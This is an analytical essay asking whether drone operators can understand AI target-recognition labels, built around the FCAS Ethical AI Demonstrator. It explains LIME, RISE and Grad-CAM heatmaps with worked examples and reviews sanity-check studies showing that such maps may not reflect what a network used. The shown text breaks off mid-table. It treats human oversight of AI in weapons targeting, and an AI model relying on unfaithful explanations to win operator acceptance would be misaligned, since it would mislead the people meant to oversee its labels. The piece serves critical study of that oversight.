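# Can a Human Operator Understand an AI Targeting Classification?

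## What does the operator see, and what would count as understanding it?

Automatic target recognition is software that finds objects in images or other sensor data and assigns each one a type, such as a particular model of air-defence vehicle. It exists because a drone's camera can deliver far more pictures than a crew has time to study. In many designs, a human operator sees the software's label on a screen and then confirms it, rejects it or asks for more information. Engineers call this a decision-support system, meaning that the software gathers information and makes recommendations while a person formally decides. Whether the operator is in charge in practice depends a good deal on how well they understand the label, which often comes from a neural network, a program that turns an input into scores through many layers of arithmetic.

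Most military recognition systems are secret, but the builders of the FCAS Ethical AI Demonstrator have described it publicly. It is a simulation for the Future Combat Air System (FCAS), a plan by Germany, France and Spain for a new fighter jet with accompanying drones and a shared data network. Airbus Defence and Space, the lead German company in the plan, hired the research institute Fraunhofer FKIE and the firm DMI Solutions to develop the demonstrator. According to Fraunhofer FKIE's press release on the contract, *How to implement ethical and legal principles for AI in defence*, the goal is to lay the foundations for the later certification and ethical approval of FCAS. Visitors take the role of the operator in the simulation, which controls no weapon.

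The scenario appears in FCAS Forum's *FCAS Ethical AI Demonstrator* (2021), a set of slides for a Berlin meeting of the programme's expert commission on ethics. A drone flies ahead of the main force and circles over the Swiss town of Affoltern am Albis, where an imaginary enemy is defending a power relay station with SA-22s. The SA-22, Pantsir in Russian, is a truck with a radar, twelve missiles and two double-barrelled 30 mm cannons. It can launch at a target four to six seconds after acquiring it. The operator has to review as many of the software's finds as possible before the enemy detects the drone and shoots it down.

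The designers deliberately made the search difficult. One SA-22 battery stays in place throughout. Two vehicles of another change position, and two more batteries drive in from the north and south while army convoys pass through, one of them as a distraction. The slides also list reasons the vehicle is hard to pick out. Its crew may cover the armament with a tarpaulin, camouflage schemes differ, and many civilian trucks look similar, as do some military trucks on the operator's own side. In the United Arab Emirates, the SA-22 is mounted on a German-made truck.

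Rinke (2026), in *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project*, reported on 8 June that Chancellor Merz and President Macron had agreed to scrap the fighter at the centre of FCAS after months of deadlock, though other parts, such as the secure network or "combat cloud", might continue under the old name. Macron said in July that cooperation continued on everything except the joint aircraft and its engines, according to Boursorama's *Berlin et Paris resserrent les rangs après l'échec du Scaf* (2026). By 30 November Merz was in talks with Italy about joining a different fighter programme, as Yeni Şafak reported in *Merz says Germany, Italy will discuss sixth-generation fighter jet program* (2026). The demonstrator does not need the jet. It runs in a web browser on synthetic video, and the situation it stages, one person with a type label and very little time, can arise in any armed force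 that puts recognition software on a drone.

### Two displays

There are two versions of the operator's screen in circulation, and they offer different things as an explanation.

The 2021 slides show the operator's view of a landscape from above, with four objects marked 70, 83, 62 and 65 per cent. A panel for the 83 per cent object reads "SA22 (83%)", and an enlarged view of the vehicle has one part labelled "Radar" and another "Cannon". Buttons below let the operator confirm, reject, review, investigate or edit. Two other fields are labelled "RoE" and "SIGINT".

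*FCAS Ethical AI Demonstrator* (Osswald, Bartolosch and colleagues, 2023), a short conference paper by the people who built the demonstrator, shows the later version. The software has again picked out four objects as air-defence systems. The operator can confirm a detection, reject it or mark it for further investigation, and a list on the left shows the vehicle type. On the right, a heatmap replaces the words used on the 2021 screen. It highlights the regions of the image said to have mattered most for the label, but does not name the parts it highlights.

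"Cannon" is a claim in the operator's own vocabulary, and she can check it against the picture. A bright patch on a heatmap marks only a location, so she has to supply the word herself. If the patch lies over the turret, she will probably think "the cannon", although the software may have responded to the edge of a shadow there. Named parts also need explaining, because a program must classify a shape as a radar before it can write "Radar" on the picture. The slides do not show whether the 83 per cent depended on those two parts. The type label could have come from one program and the part names from another, and the names would then describe the vehicle correctly without explaining how the software arrived at "SA22". Given these differences between heatmaps and named parts, evidence that people do well or badly with the former does not carry over to the latter without further argument.

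### From image to label

A chain of steps connects the camera to the panel, and Osswald and colleagues describe most of them for the 2023 version. The first step is a video from the simulator that Airbus uses to train pilots. A single 4K frame holds roughly eight million pixels, and the software treats each pixel as three numbers, for red, green and blue.

The software first detects areas of the frame that might contain something of interest, and this appears on the screen as a mark around an object. It then classifies the object by type. In the demonstrator, an in-house Airbus program called CeMoreDeep does both, using two components in series.

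The front component is a convolutional neural network, a type commonly used for images. Each layer slides small grids of numbers across the picture, multiplies them by the values underneath, adds up the products and passes the sums to the next layer. The numbers in the grids, called weights, are set by a training program rather than by hand. The program runs the network on labelled examples, the training data, and adjusts the weights a little each time the output misses the correct label. In networks of this kind, the early layers tend to respond to edges and patches of colour, and the later ones to larger arrangements. The network outputs a list of numbers that engineers call features, but any one feature need not stand for a radar, a wheel or anything else that has a name.

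The features go to a support vector machine, a much simpler kind of classifier. During training it finds a boundary that separates the examples of one type from the rest, and it scores a new object by the side of the boundary on which the object falls and by how far away it lies. In its plainest form the calculation is

$$s = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b$$

where the $x$ values are the features and the $w$ values and $b$ are numbers that training has set. If $s$ is above zero the object counts as an SA-22, and if it is below zero it does not. With three features called "radar", "cannon" and "wheels" an operator could read off which of them had carried the decision. With hundreds of features that have no names, the formula is exactly as precise and of no use to her.

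The score $s$ measures distance from a boundary, so a further step must convert it to a percentage before it can appear on screen as a confidence score, the number that the software attaches to a label. Osswald and colleagues do not describe that step, although what an operator may conclude from "83 per cent" depends on it. Another Airbus program follows each object from frame to frame, steadies the track, and calculates the object's latitude and longitude so that it can appear on a map.

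The final element is the threshold, the confidence score above which the operator sees an object marked as a probable target. Neither the slides nor the 2023 paper gives a figure for the demonstrator, but the four scores on the 2021 slide show how the choice changes what the operator sees. All four objects appear at a threshold of 60 per cent, two at 68 per cent and only one at 80 per cent. Lowering the threshold marks more harmless trucks as suspected air defences, while raising it leaves more real SA-22s unmarked. An unmarked vehicle has no panel, named parts or heatmap to examine, so explanations of labels can help the operator only with objects that the system has labelled.

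The heatmap comes from a separate calculation about how this chain produced its label. Osswald and colleagues had the recognition program only as a black box, meaning they could feed it images and read its answers but could not use its inner workings. They therefore chose LIME, an explanation method (a procedure that produces an account of why a model gave an output) that needs no access to the inside. LIME feeds altered copies of the image to the program and infers from the changing answers which regions affected them. The label would have been the same without the heatmap, and either can be wrong while the other is right.

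### A type is not yet a target

Even if the label is correct and the vehicle is an SA-22, the operator still does not know whether anyone may lawfully attack it. The United Arab Emirates also owns SA-22s, as the slides point out, so the type does not establish whose vehicle it is. Its crew may have abandoned it or be trying to surrender. In the scenario, one of the batteries drives to a farm south of the village of Zwillikon. Whether people are living on that farm matters a great deal to the lawfulness of a strike under the law of armed conflict, but has no bearing on whether the vehicle is an SA-22.

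The 2021 screen separates some of this. It has separate fields for the type, the rules of engagement (RoE), which specify when a force may open fire, and signals intelligence (SIGINT), such as intercepted radar emissions. An intercepted emission is evidence about what the object is and whether its radar is on, whereas the rules of engagement concern what the operator's side may do about it. But all of these fields are on one panel with one "Confirm" button, and the panel does not make clear whether clicking it confirms the type or the target.

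The wording in the 2023 paper shifts in the same way. In one place the user confirms or rejects a "detection", and in another she verifies or rejects a "detected target". The commission behind the demonstrator saw an open question here. According to FCAS Forum's *FCAS AG Technical Responsibility Minutes of the meeting* (2023), after hearing about the demonstrator's progress, members asked whether the AI should deliver a legally compliant result, and whether it would have to understand a rule or merely act in line with it. One suggestion was that politics and ethics should define which decisions an AI may make at all. The minutes record no agreed answer.

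Even a complete explanation of why the software put "SA22" on the operator's screen explains only the object's type, and does not yet give her a reason to fire. The greater danger is that a vivid account of why the object is an SA-22 can feel like an account of why it is a target, because her mission is to find SA-22s.

### Five tests of understanding

Even for the type alone, people disagree about what understanding would be. Preece, Harborne, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Stakeholders in Explainable AI*, put the lack of consensus over the word "explainable" down to the several communities that use it, whose concerns are broadly compatible without being the same. An engineer who wants to repair a network and a pilot who has seconds to judge a truck are asking for different things. It helps to set the word aside and ask what an operator who understood a classification would be able to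 do:

1. She can name the evidence for the label.
2. She can say why it is this type and not a similar one.
3. She can predict when the software will fail.
4. She can notice that the label in front of her is wrong.
5. She can give her reasons to a commander or an investigator.

Which of these abilities an explanation can support depends on its kind. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (Sheh and Monteath, 2018) sorts explanations by source (where their information comes from), depth (whether they cover only the trained model or also how training produced it) and scope (whether they cover one decision or the system's behaviour in general). Its examples are dated, but the scheme fits the demonstrator closely.

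The least demanding kind of understanding is being able to name the evidence. The operator can point to the bright patch on a heatmap, or read out "cannon", without learning anything about the software. Her answer is useful only if the explanation is faithful, meaning that it matches what the model computed, whether or not it looks sensible to a person. Even a faithful heatmap shows only which attributes of the input mattered, not how the model used them, so Sheh and Monteath class such maps as "attribute identity" explanations.

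An operator needs that missing part to tell one type from another. The Tunguska, an older Soviet air-defence vehicle that runs on tracks, also has a radar and double-barrelled 30 mm cannons, so an operator who sees only the two marked parts cannot say why the label is SA-22 and not Tunguska. She would need a contrastive explanation, which says why the label is this type and not a named alternative. It would have to cite whatever separated the two in the model's arithmetic, perhaps the chassis or the missile tubes. In Sheh and Monteath's terms this is "attribute use", and it has to include some information about the decision boundary, the point at which one label gives way to another. Which features the explanation must cite depends on the alternative. The cannons are enough if the worry is that the object might be a timber lorry.

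To predict failures, the operator needs to know more than any single label can show her. If the score depends heavily on the cannon, covering it with a tarpaulin should lower the score, and an operator who knew this would be wary of a column of covered trucks that the software had left unmarked. She would also want to know what was in the training data. Engineers speak of distribution shift when the conditions of use differ from those of the training data, for example when software trained on vehicles in summer fields has to find them in snow. Sheh and Monteath use the example of a military system that mistakes a turtle for a weapon. The people in charge would want to know which features of the turtle misled it, and also how training led to the error, since that might suggest where else the system will make the same mistake. Sheh and Monteath found that the research literature had largely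 ignored explanations that go back to training and explanations that teach a person about the system's general behaviour, and the heatmap in the demonstrator provides neither.

Spotting a wrong label is the ability that matters most in the moment, and it doesn't always require understanding the software. An operator who knows her vehicles may look at the enlarged picture, see a mobile crane and reject the label without knowing how the software works. An explanation becomes useful when she can't judge by eye because the object is far off or half covered, but in those cases it could also lead her to accept a wrong label. Bert van Heukelom, the managing director of DMI Solutions, said in the Fraunhofer FKIE press release that recommendations need a proper display "in order to be well understood and accepted". When a label is wrong, however, understanding it well should lead the operator to reject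 it. Researchers can measure this ability directly by mixing false labels with true ones and counting how many of the false ones people catch. The demonstrator's interface collects its users' reactions, but the 2023 paper reports no such count.

Different people need different reasons from the operator. A commander on the radio wants to know within a minute what else supports the label, while an investigator months later wants to know what the software computed. Sheh and Monteath call an explanation "introspective" if it comes from the same process that produced the decision and keeps its meaning, and "post-hoc rationalisation" if it comes from watching that process from outside, as LIME does. They think a plausible story is good enough when a service robot has surprised its owner, but they ask for introspective explanations for investigations and legal compliance. They add that a user may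 be unable to tell which kind she has been given, so an operator could in good faith give an investigator a reason that had nothing to do with the label. Handing over the network's weights would not help, because although a printout of every weight and intermediate result is introspective in a strict sense, as Sheh and Monteath concede, nobody could understand it for any realistic problem.

Osswald and colleagues, who built the demonstrator, write that its heatmap helps users better understand how the recognition model reaches its decisions and judge the quality of its classifications. They present it as a means of keeping the operator in meaningful control. Critics of the earlier screen, which named the vehicle's parts, deny that it lets an operator understand why the software chose a label. They object that marking a radar and a cannon does not show the operator how the software concluded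 that those shapes were a radar and a cannon, or that the two belonged to an SA-22 rather than another vehicle. A full explanation would have to cover the data and how the software processes them, and the critics doubt that a soldier without training in computer science could follow it.

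## How are highlighted image regions computed, and what do they leave unexplained?

Each bright patch on a heatmap represents a number, which for a small case can be calculated by hand. One way to compute it is to hide parts of the image and record how the score for the label changes, which requires only the ability to run the recognition program. LIME, the method used in the FCAS demonstrator, works this way, as does RISE. The other way is to trace the score back through the layers of the neural network, which requires access to the network itself. Grad-CAM is probably the best known method of this kind.

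### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, presented LIME as a way to explain the output of any classifier. The name stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. "Model-agnostic" means that the method uses only the pictures that go in and the scores that come out. "Local" means that the explanation holds for this picture and for pictures very like it, and may fail elsewhere. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, describe what the standard software does if nobody changes its settings:

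1. It cuts the picture into patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours, called superpixels. A typical picture yields about a hundred.
2. It makes 1,000 altered copies. In each copy every patch has an even chance of staying visible, and the software paints over the others with their own average colour.
3. It runs the recognition program on every copy and records the score for the label.
4. It fits a simple formula that predicts the score from the list of visible patches.
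5. It highlights the patches with the largest positive numbers in that formula, usually five of them.

The simple formula is a sum, $\beta_0 + \beta_1 z_1 + \dots + \beta_d z_d$, in which $z_j$ is 1 if patch $j$ is visible and 0 if it is not. The coefficient $\beta_j$ is then the amount that patch $j$ adds to the score when it is visible. LIME chooses the coefficients that make this total as small as possible:

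$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i\,\bigl(y_i - \beta_0 - \beta_1 z_{i1} - \dots - \beta_d z_{id}\bigr)^2 + \lambda \lVert \beta \rVert^2$$

In words: for each altered copy $i$, take the gap between the real score $y_i$ and the score that the simple formula predicts, square it, multiply it by a weight $\pi_i$, and add up the results. The last term discourages large coefficients and hardly matters with 1,000 copies. The weight gives more influence to copies that resemble the original:

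$$\pi_i = \exp\left(-\frac{(1-\sqrt{1-h_i})^2}{2\nu^2}\right)$$

Here $h_i$ is the share of patches hidden in copy $i$, and $\nu$ is 0.25 by default. A copy with half its patches hidden counts about half as much as the original, and one with three quarters hidden counts about 14 per cent as much.

Ribeiro and colleagues define LIME more generally as choosing, from the simple models $g$ that a person could read, the one that minimizes $\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x) + \Omega(g)$. The first term measures how badly $g$ imitates the real program $f$ near the picture $x$, and the second measures how complicated $g$ is. The method deliberately gives up some accuracy because nobody can take in a formula with hundreds of terms.

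The software divides the image into patches by colour, without identifying the objects in it. *LIMEcraft* (2021) calls the result unacceptable when something partly covers an object or the image is noisy. Both problems could easily occur when a drone films an SA-22 under a tarpaulin. A patch that the operator takes to be "the gun" may contain half a barrel and some hedge.

How the image is divided into patches also changes the coefficients LIME gives them. Garreau and Mardaoui worked out these coefficients for a simple detector that scores 1 if it finds a complete shape and 0 otherwise. If the shape falls inside one patch, that patch gets a coefficient of about 1, but if it spans three patches, each gets about a quarter. They also point out that a patch that matters can get a coefficient near zero if its average colour looks much like the original, because LIME hides a patch by painting it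 that colour. Painting the flat green side of a truck the same green, for example, barely changes the image.

Some evidence is a property of the whole image, so highlighting patches can't show it. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". No choice of visible patches could explain that label. A recognition program that responded to the overall tint of one drone's camera would have the same problem.

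### Eight versions of one picture

Suppose the recognition program labels an object "SA-22" with a score of 0.83, and the picture has only three regions: the radar, the gun and the background. There are eight ways to show or hide these regions, so LIME can try them all instead of sampling at random. The scores below are fictional.

| Visible regions | Score for "SA-22" |
|---|---|
| none | 0.05 |
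| radar | 0.30 |
| gun | 0.15 |
| background | 0.20 |
| radar and gun | 0.50 |
| radar and background | 0.55 |
| gun and background | 0.35 |
| all three | 0.83 |

The radar's contribution is the average of the four scores with the radar visible, 0.545, minus the average of the four with it hidden, 0.1875, which gives 0.36. The same calculation gives 0.23 for the background and 0.18 for the gun. These are the coefficients of a linear fit that weights all eight pictures equally. With LIME's default weights, the coefficients are 0.42 for the radar, 0.28 for the background and 0.23 for the gun.

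So the background contributed more to the label than the gun did. A heatmap of the whole picture would show the operator this, because part of the field would light up. A display that marked only parts of the vehicle, as the demonstrator's 2021 screen did, would show her "Radar" and "Cannon", both correctly placed, and she would have no reason to suspect that anything else had affected the label.

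The background could matter a great deal to the operator. With it hidden, the same truck scores 0.50, lower than any of the four scores on the 2021 screen. At a threshold of 60 per cent, an SA-22 parked in front of different scenery might not appear as a probable target. Background can be legitimate evidence, since air-defence vehicles tend to stand near things worth defending, but the enemy can move them to different surroundings.

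Classifiers do learn such shortcuts. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on twenty photographs of wolves and huskies, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On sixty further pictures, it predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light area at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. LIME revealed the shortcut by highlighting the snow. This is an advantage of heatmaps over named parts, because a list of ears, muzzle and tail would not have revealed the problem.

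The user must also choose how many patches to highlight, because LIME has no rule for it, as *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* (2024) points out. In the worked example, highlighting one region shows the operator the radar, while highlighting two adds the background, which may start to worry her.

The eight scores also reflect interactions between regions, which no choice of display would reveal. Starting from the empty picture's 0.05, the radar alone adds 0.25, the background alone 0.15 and the gun alone 0.10. These add up to 0.55, but the full picture scores 0.83. The other 0.28 appears only when regions are visible in combination. The fitted formula can only add separate contributions, so it spreads the 0.28 over the three coefficients and still predicts only 0.75 for the full picture. An operator who reads "radar 0.36" can't tell how much of it depended on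 the radar being seen with the gun or against that particular field. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that where a model is strongly non-linear even close to the picture in question, there may be no faithful explanation of this kind. They suggest showing the user an estimate of how well the simple formula fits. That would be a sensible addition to an operator's screen, though I know of no rule for how poor a fit should make her ignore the map.

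### RISE and Grad-CAM

RISE, short for Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation, dispenses with the patches. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, define the importance of a pixel $\lambda$ as

$$S(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(I \odot M) \mid M(\lambda) = 1\bigr]$$

where $I$ is the picture, $M$ is a random mask that darkens some of it, $I \odot M$ is the darkened picture and $f$ is the score for the label. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) has a plainer wording: the mean prediction when a given pixel is included. In practice the software tries $N$ masks and computes

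$$S(\lambda) \approx \frac{s_1 M_1(\lambda) + s_2 M_2(\lambda) + \dots + s_N M_N(\lambda)}{N p}$$

where $s_i$ is the score that the picture receives under mask $M_i$, and $p$ is the share of the picture that the masks leave visible on average. In words, the software adds up the masks, counting each in proportion to its score, and then corrects for how many masks there were and how much they left visible.

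In RISE, Petsiuk and colleagues make each mask from a coarse seven-by-seven grid. They switch each cell on or off with equal probability, enlarge the grid to the size of the image with soft edges, and shift it by a random distance. They use a coarse grid because darkening single pixels at random would produce speckled images, on which a network's scores can vary erratically. They used 4,000 masks for one network and 8,000 for another. Like LIME, RISE needs no access to the network's internal workings.

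If darkening the three regions of the SA-22 picture produced the same eight scores, RISE would give the radar 0.55, the background 0.48 and the gun 0.46. The order is the same as LIME's, but the values are closer together because each includes the average over all eight pictures, 0.37. Even a region with no influence would get 0.37. The display has to stretch the values over a range of colours to make them readable, so the 0.09 gap between the radar and the gun can look like the difference between red and blue.

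Grad-CAM takes the other route. A convolutional network's layers produce feature maps, grids of numbers that record how strongly each learned pattern appears at each place in the picture. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, use the maps from the last convolutional layer, where they expect patterns closest to parts of objects. For the label $c$ with score $y^c$, each feature map $A^k$ gets a weight

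$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

The fraction on the right is a gradient: it says how much the score would rise if the value of map $k$ at position $(i,j)$ rose slightly. The weight is the average of these gradients over all $Z$ positions. The heatmap is then

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Bigr)$$

which means: multiply each feature map by its weight, add the maps together, and replace every negative result with zero. Take two feature maps with weights of 0.5 and −0.3. Where their values are 0.9 and 0.4, the sum is 0.33 and the spot lights up. Where they are 0.1 and 0.8, it is −0.19, and the spot stays dark. Anything in the picture that spoke against "SA-22" therefore disappears, just as it does from LIME's usual display of positive patches. An operator deciding whether to reject a label would presumably like to see it.

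| | LIME | RISE | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the network's inside | not needed | not needed | needed |
| Meaning of a bright spot | showing this patch raises the fitted score | the score is high on average when this pixel is visible | weighted feature maps are strong here |
| Work per picture | 1,000 runs by default | 4,000 to 8,000 runs in the original tests | one run forwards and part of one backwards |

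The difference in computation matters to an operator facing a vehicle that can launch within six seconds. In 2016, LIME took around ten minutes to explain a single output of a large image network, according to Ribeiro and colleagues. Processors are now much faster, but thousands of runs per object are still a burden for a drone with several objects in view. Osswald and colleagues describe how the demonstrator's browser loads its LIME results from a server while a recorded video plays, so its users never face that delay. Grad-CAM would be the natural choice for speed, but Airbus supplied the recognition program as a black box, so commercial secrecy limits which explanations the operator can have, regardless of which one she needs.

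Grad-CAM's map is also coarse, at 14 by 14 cells for the networks in the original paper. Selvaraju and colleagues write that it easily picks out a cat but does not make clear why the network answered "tiger cat" in particular. They combine it with a finer method that brings out the stripes and pointed ears. The viewer still has to recognise the stripes and know that they distinguish a tiger cat from other cats.

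### The whaling ship

The best case for highlighting comes from *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), a white paper by Hensoldt, a German maker of military sensors, and Fraunhofer IOSB, a research institute in Karlsruhe. In its example, a submarine on a surveillance mission scans the horizon with a camera mast. The software finds three vessels, matching an earlier sonar scan, and labels two civilian. It can't settle on a label for the third, so it puts a red box around that vessel and warns that a wrong choice could harm the submarine or civilians.

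The officer clicks "analyse", and the system logs the click. He sees two heatmaps, one for the military label and one for the civilian label. A panel gives the vessel's range, course and speed, and explains what they would mean in each case. If the vessel is a fishing boat, a collision rule applies because it is close and heading towards the submarine. If it is a warship, the same movements point to an attack. The heatmap for the military label highlights the front of the vessel. The officer zooms in, recognises a whaling harpoon, concludes that the vessel is a fishing boat and orders the submarine to dive to a safe depth.

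Hensoldt and Fraunhofer IOSB ran a classifier on a photograph of a whaling ship to show that the technology exists. They had trained it on the twenty largest classes in a commercial database of warships. Its top two answers were "training ship" (28 per cent), which they treat as more or less civilian, and "patrol boat" (20 per cent), which is military. RISE highlighted the harpoon for the military label and the rigging for the civilian one.

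This example is an illustration, not an experiment. No officer took part, and the white paper calls the photograph a "specifically chosen data sample" and doesn't report how many pictures had useless or misleading heatmaps. The example is still worth examining because the heatmap was only one of several things that helped the imaginary officer.

The officer could tell from the two low and similar percentages that the software was unsure, even without any highlighting. The heatmap pointed him to the bow. When he zoomed in, he recognized a harpoon, and he knew that harpoons belong on whalers and that whalers are civilian. A careful officer with a good zoom might well have checked the bow anyway, since a small warship often carries its gun there. The heatmap would be more useful on a large, cluttered picture.

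An officer who has never seen a whaler could look at the same heatmap, see something long on a mount at the bow, and take it for a deck gun. The heatmap would then have drawn his attention to the feature most likely to persuade him that the wrong label is right. Finding out how often this happens would require experiments comparing officers who have only the zoom with officers who also have the heatmap.

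The software also appears to have had no label for the correct ship type. Hensoldt and Fraunhofer IOSB remark that the system seems unable to identify the whaling ship, presumably because there were no whalers in the training data. A whaler is neither a training ship nor a patrol boat, so the two heatmaps explained two wrong types. The officer solved the problem by considering a type outside the software's list of labels.

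The design's use of a separate map for each competing label is worth copying, and in this case the maps the officer saw differed. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, criticises showing only the map for the correct label. In her example, the map that supposedly explains the label "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute". If the maps for "SA-22" and "timber lorry" both highlighted the whole truck, the operator would have to see both to learn that neither was very informative.

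### Where an explanation can stop

The critics of the demonstrator's 2021 screen would say that even in the whaling ship case, the officer did not understand the software. They object that marking the radar and cannon does not explain how the classifier gets from pixels to parts, or from parts to type. The same objection applies to the harpoon, because the officer learned what was on the bow but not how the classifier got from those pixels to "patrol boat".

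The critics are right about the step from parts to type, and the research literature supports them. Like Sheh and Monteath, Rudin points out that heatmaps don't show what a network does with the regions they highlight. In an example from the original LIME paper, Google's Inception network labelled a picture of an acoustic guitar "electric guitar" with a probability of 0.32, against 0.24 for "acoustic guitar", and LIME highlighted the fretboard. Ribeiro and colleagues say the highlight gives insight into the mistake and increases trust, because it shows that the network was not behaving unreasonably. But acoustic guitars have fretboards too, so the highlight helps explain why the network chose "guitar" but not why it chose "electric". Likewise, a radar and two cannons fit both the SA-22 and the Tunguska, so highlighting them doesn't explain a choice between the two.

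In principle, this gap can be closed. A contrastive explanation could show what distinguished the SA-22 from the Tunguska. Or engineers could build a classifier that adds up points for named features, such as missile tubes or having wheels instead of tracks. Rudin argues for models of this general kind, whose calculations people can read, because the explanation then can't differ from what the model computes.

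The step from pixels to parts is harder to explain, because each answer raises another question. The software may classify a shape as a radar because it detects a flat panel on a turret. It detects a panel because there are four straight edges around an even surface. It detects the edges because neighbouring pixels differ, and the weights in an early layer turn that difference into a large number. Those weights got their values from training on thousands of labelled pictures, and one can then ask about the pictures.

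Every method leaves something about the classification unexplained. A classifier that adds up points for named parts still needs something to find those parts, usually another neural network. Concept-based methods, such as the one in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022), pair a highlighted region with sample images that activate the same internal feature. This gives the operator some idea of what the network responded to as well as where, but she still has to work out what the samples have in common.

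Human recognition has the same difficulty. If an experienced spotter is asked how she knows that the object on a turret is a radar, she will mention its shape and position. If she is then asked how she knows its shape, she will say that she can see it. Commanders can still understand reports from human observers, so the critics are wrong if they claim that understanding a label requires an unbroken chain of reasons.

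When a spotter can't explain any further why she said "radar", her commander can still look at the same picture with the same kind of eyes. He has a fair idea of what confuses her, such as fog, distance or tiredness, because it confuses him too. He has no such familiarity with a network, which may fail to recognise the radar because of a change in the light that neither of them would notice. Somebody has to test the network to find out what confuses it.

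An explanation can therefore reasonably stop at a claim that the operator can check without relying on the software, provided that engineers have tested the steps that produce it under conditions like hers. She doesn't need to know about the edges and weights involved in those steps. "There is a radar here" can meet this standard. She can enlarge the picture and look, and an intercepted emission may settle the matter. Testers can show the part detector a few hundred vehicles, some under tarpaulins and some in snow, and count how often it is right.

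An operator may see the radar plainly, but looking harder at the truck won't confirm that the radar is why the software chose SA-22. The score could have depended on the field behind it. A heatmap is meant to show only which part of the image drove the score, so its value to the operator depends on whether the bright patch really did, and she can't check that from her seat.

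## Do the highlighted regions show what the network used?

An operator will be inclined to believe a heatmap that highlights the radar of an SA-22, because she would have looked at the radar herself, but a procedure with no connection to the recognition program can produce much the same picture. An edge detector, for example, marks the places where brightness changes sharply, and it needs neither a neural network nor training data. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared the output of an edge detector with heatmaps for Google's Inception network and found that some of the heatmaps were strikingly similar to it. In a photograph of a truck in an open field, most of the sharp edges belong to the truck, so a map of the edges looks like a sensible explanation of why the network classified the image as "truck".

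Adebayo and colleagues concluded that visual inspection is a poor way to judge heatmaps. They devised two tests that compare a method's maps for a working network with its maps for a ruined one.

### Maps of ruined networks

In the weight test, they replaced Inception's trained weights with random numbers in 17 stages, starting with the layers nearest the output and working back until nothing the network had learned remained. At each stage they made a new heatmap for the same photograph and measured how closely it resembled the original. In the label test, they shuffled the labels in the training data and trained smaller networks until these reproduced more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels. A network trained this way can only guess on new pictures. If a method produces the same heatmap for it as for a network trained on the correct labels, the heatmap can't be showing what the second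 network learned from those labels.

| Method | What it computes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | how much the score changes when a pixel changes slightly | passed |
| Grad-CAM | weighted feature maps from the last convolutional layer | passed |
| Guided backpropagation | the gradient, with negative values removed at each layer on the way back | failed |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM multiplied by guided backpropagation | failed |
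| Integrated Gradients, gradient × input | gradients multiplied by the pixel values | mixed |

Selvaraju and colleagues combined Grad-CAM with guided backpropagation, which shows finer detail, to bring out the stripes of the tiger cat. The combined map did not change however many of the network's weights Adebayo and colleagues scrambled, so the fine detail came from the picture and owed little to what the network had learned. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to use the map to tell an SA-22 from a Tunguska, because that detail would help most.

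After scrambling, the positive and negative values in the Integrated Gradients maps no longer matched the originals, so by that measure the maps had changed completely. But a viewer could still see the bird from the photograph, because multiplying a picture of a bird by random numbers leaves its outline visible.

Adebayo and colleagues did not test LIME, the method in the FCAS demonstrator. Scrambling the program's weights would change LIME's coefficients, because these depend on the program's scores. But the outlines of the highlighted patches come from the colours in the picture, so a patch can follow the edge of a turret even if the program is classifying at random.

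*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) defends some of the methods that failed, arguing that the results depend on the task. When a picture contains a single object, there is little else to highlight, so even a ruined network may yield a map of that object. The paper therefore trained networks on pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed this modified test and highlighted the right object. A method's failure in 2018 may therefore reflect the photographs as much as the method, and testers would do well to use pictures with several objects where the one that determines the label is known.

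Passing the weight test is also weaker evidence than it sounds. A program that turned a network's weights into a pattern of coloured dots would pass, even though the dots would explain nothing. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the test to a new vision transformer, a type of network that cuts a picture into small squares and relates them to one another. The maps changed a great deal when the weights were random, which the paper takes as a sign that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". The result shows that the maps depend on the weights, but it doesn't establish that they highlight what the network used.

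### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that methods that are both "complete" and "linear" can fail to predict how a score would respond to a change, though people commonly use them for this. A method is complete if the contributions it assigns add up to the difference between the score for this picture and the average score for some baseline, such as an all-black picture. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate effects from each feature, the method credits each feature with only its own effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, two of the most widely used methods, have both properties.

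Suppose a user wants to know which of two ways the score behaves when one feature changes a little, for instance whether it rises or falls. She sees only the contribution that the method assigns to that feature. According to the theorem, no rule for reading that number can beat guessing across all the models in question. In the notation of statistical tests,

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \leq 1$$

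where specificity is the guaranteed chance of being right when the score behaves in one way, and sensitivity the guaranteed chance when it behaves in the other. A coin toss scores 0.5 on each and so reaches 1 already.

The proof requires that the feature can vary continuously around its present value and that part of the baseline lies outside the small range the user cares about. It also requires models flexible enough to behave in any chosen way inside that range while following straight segments outside it, as neural networks of moderate size generally are.

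A made-up example with one feature, the brightness of the field behind a truck, shows why this happens. The field in the actual picture has a brightness of 0.5, and the baseline is black, or 0. Three programs give these scores for "SA-22":

| Program | Score at 0 (baseline) | Score at 0.4 | Score at 0.5 (the picture) | Score at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
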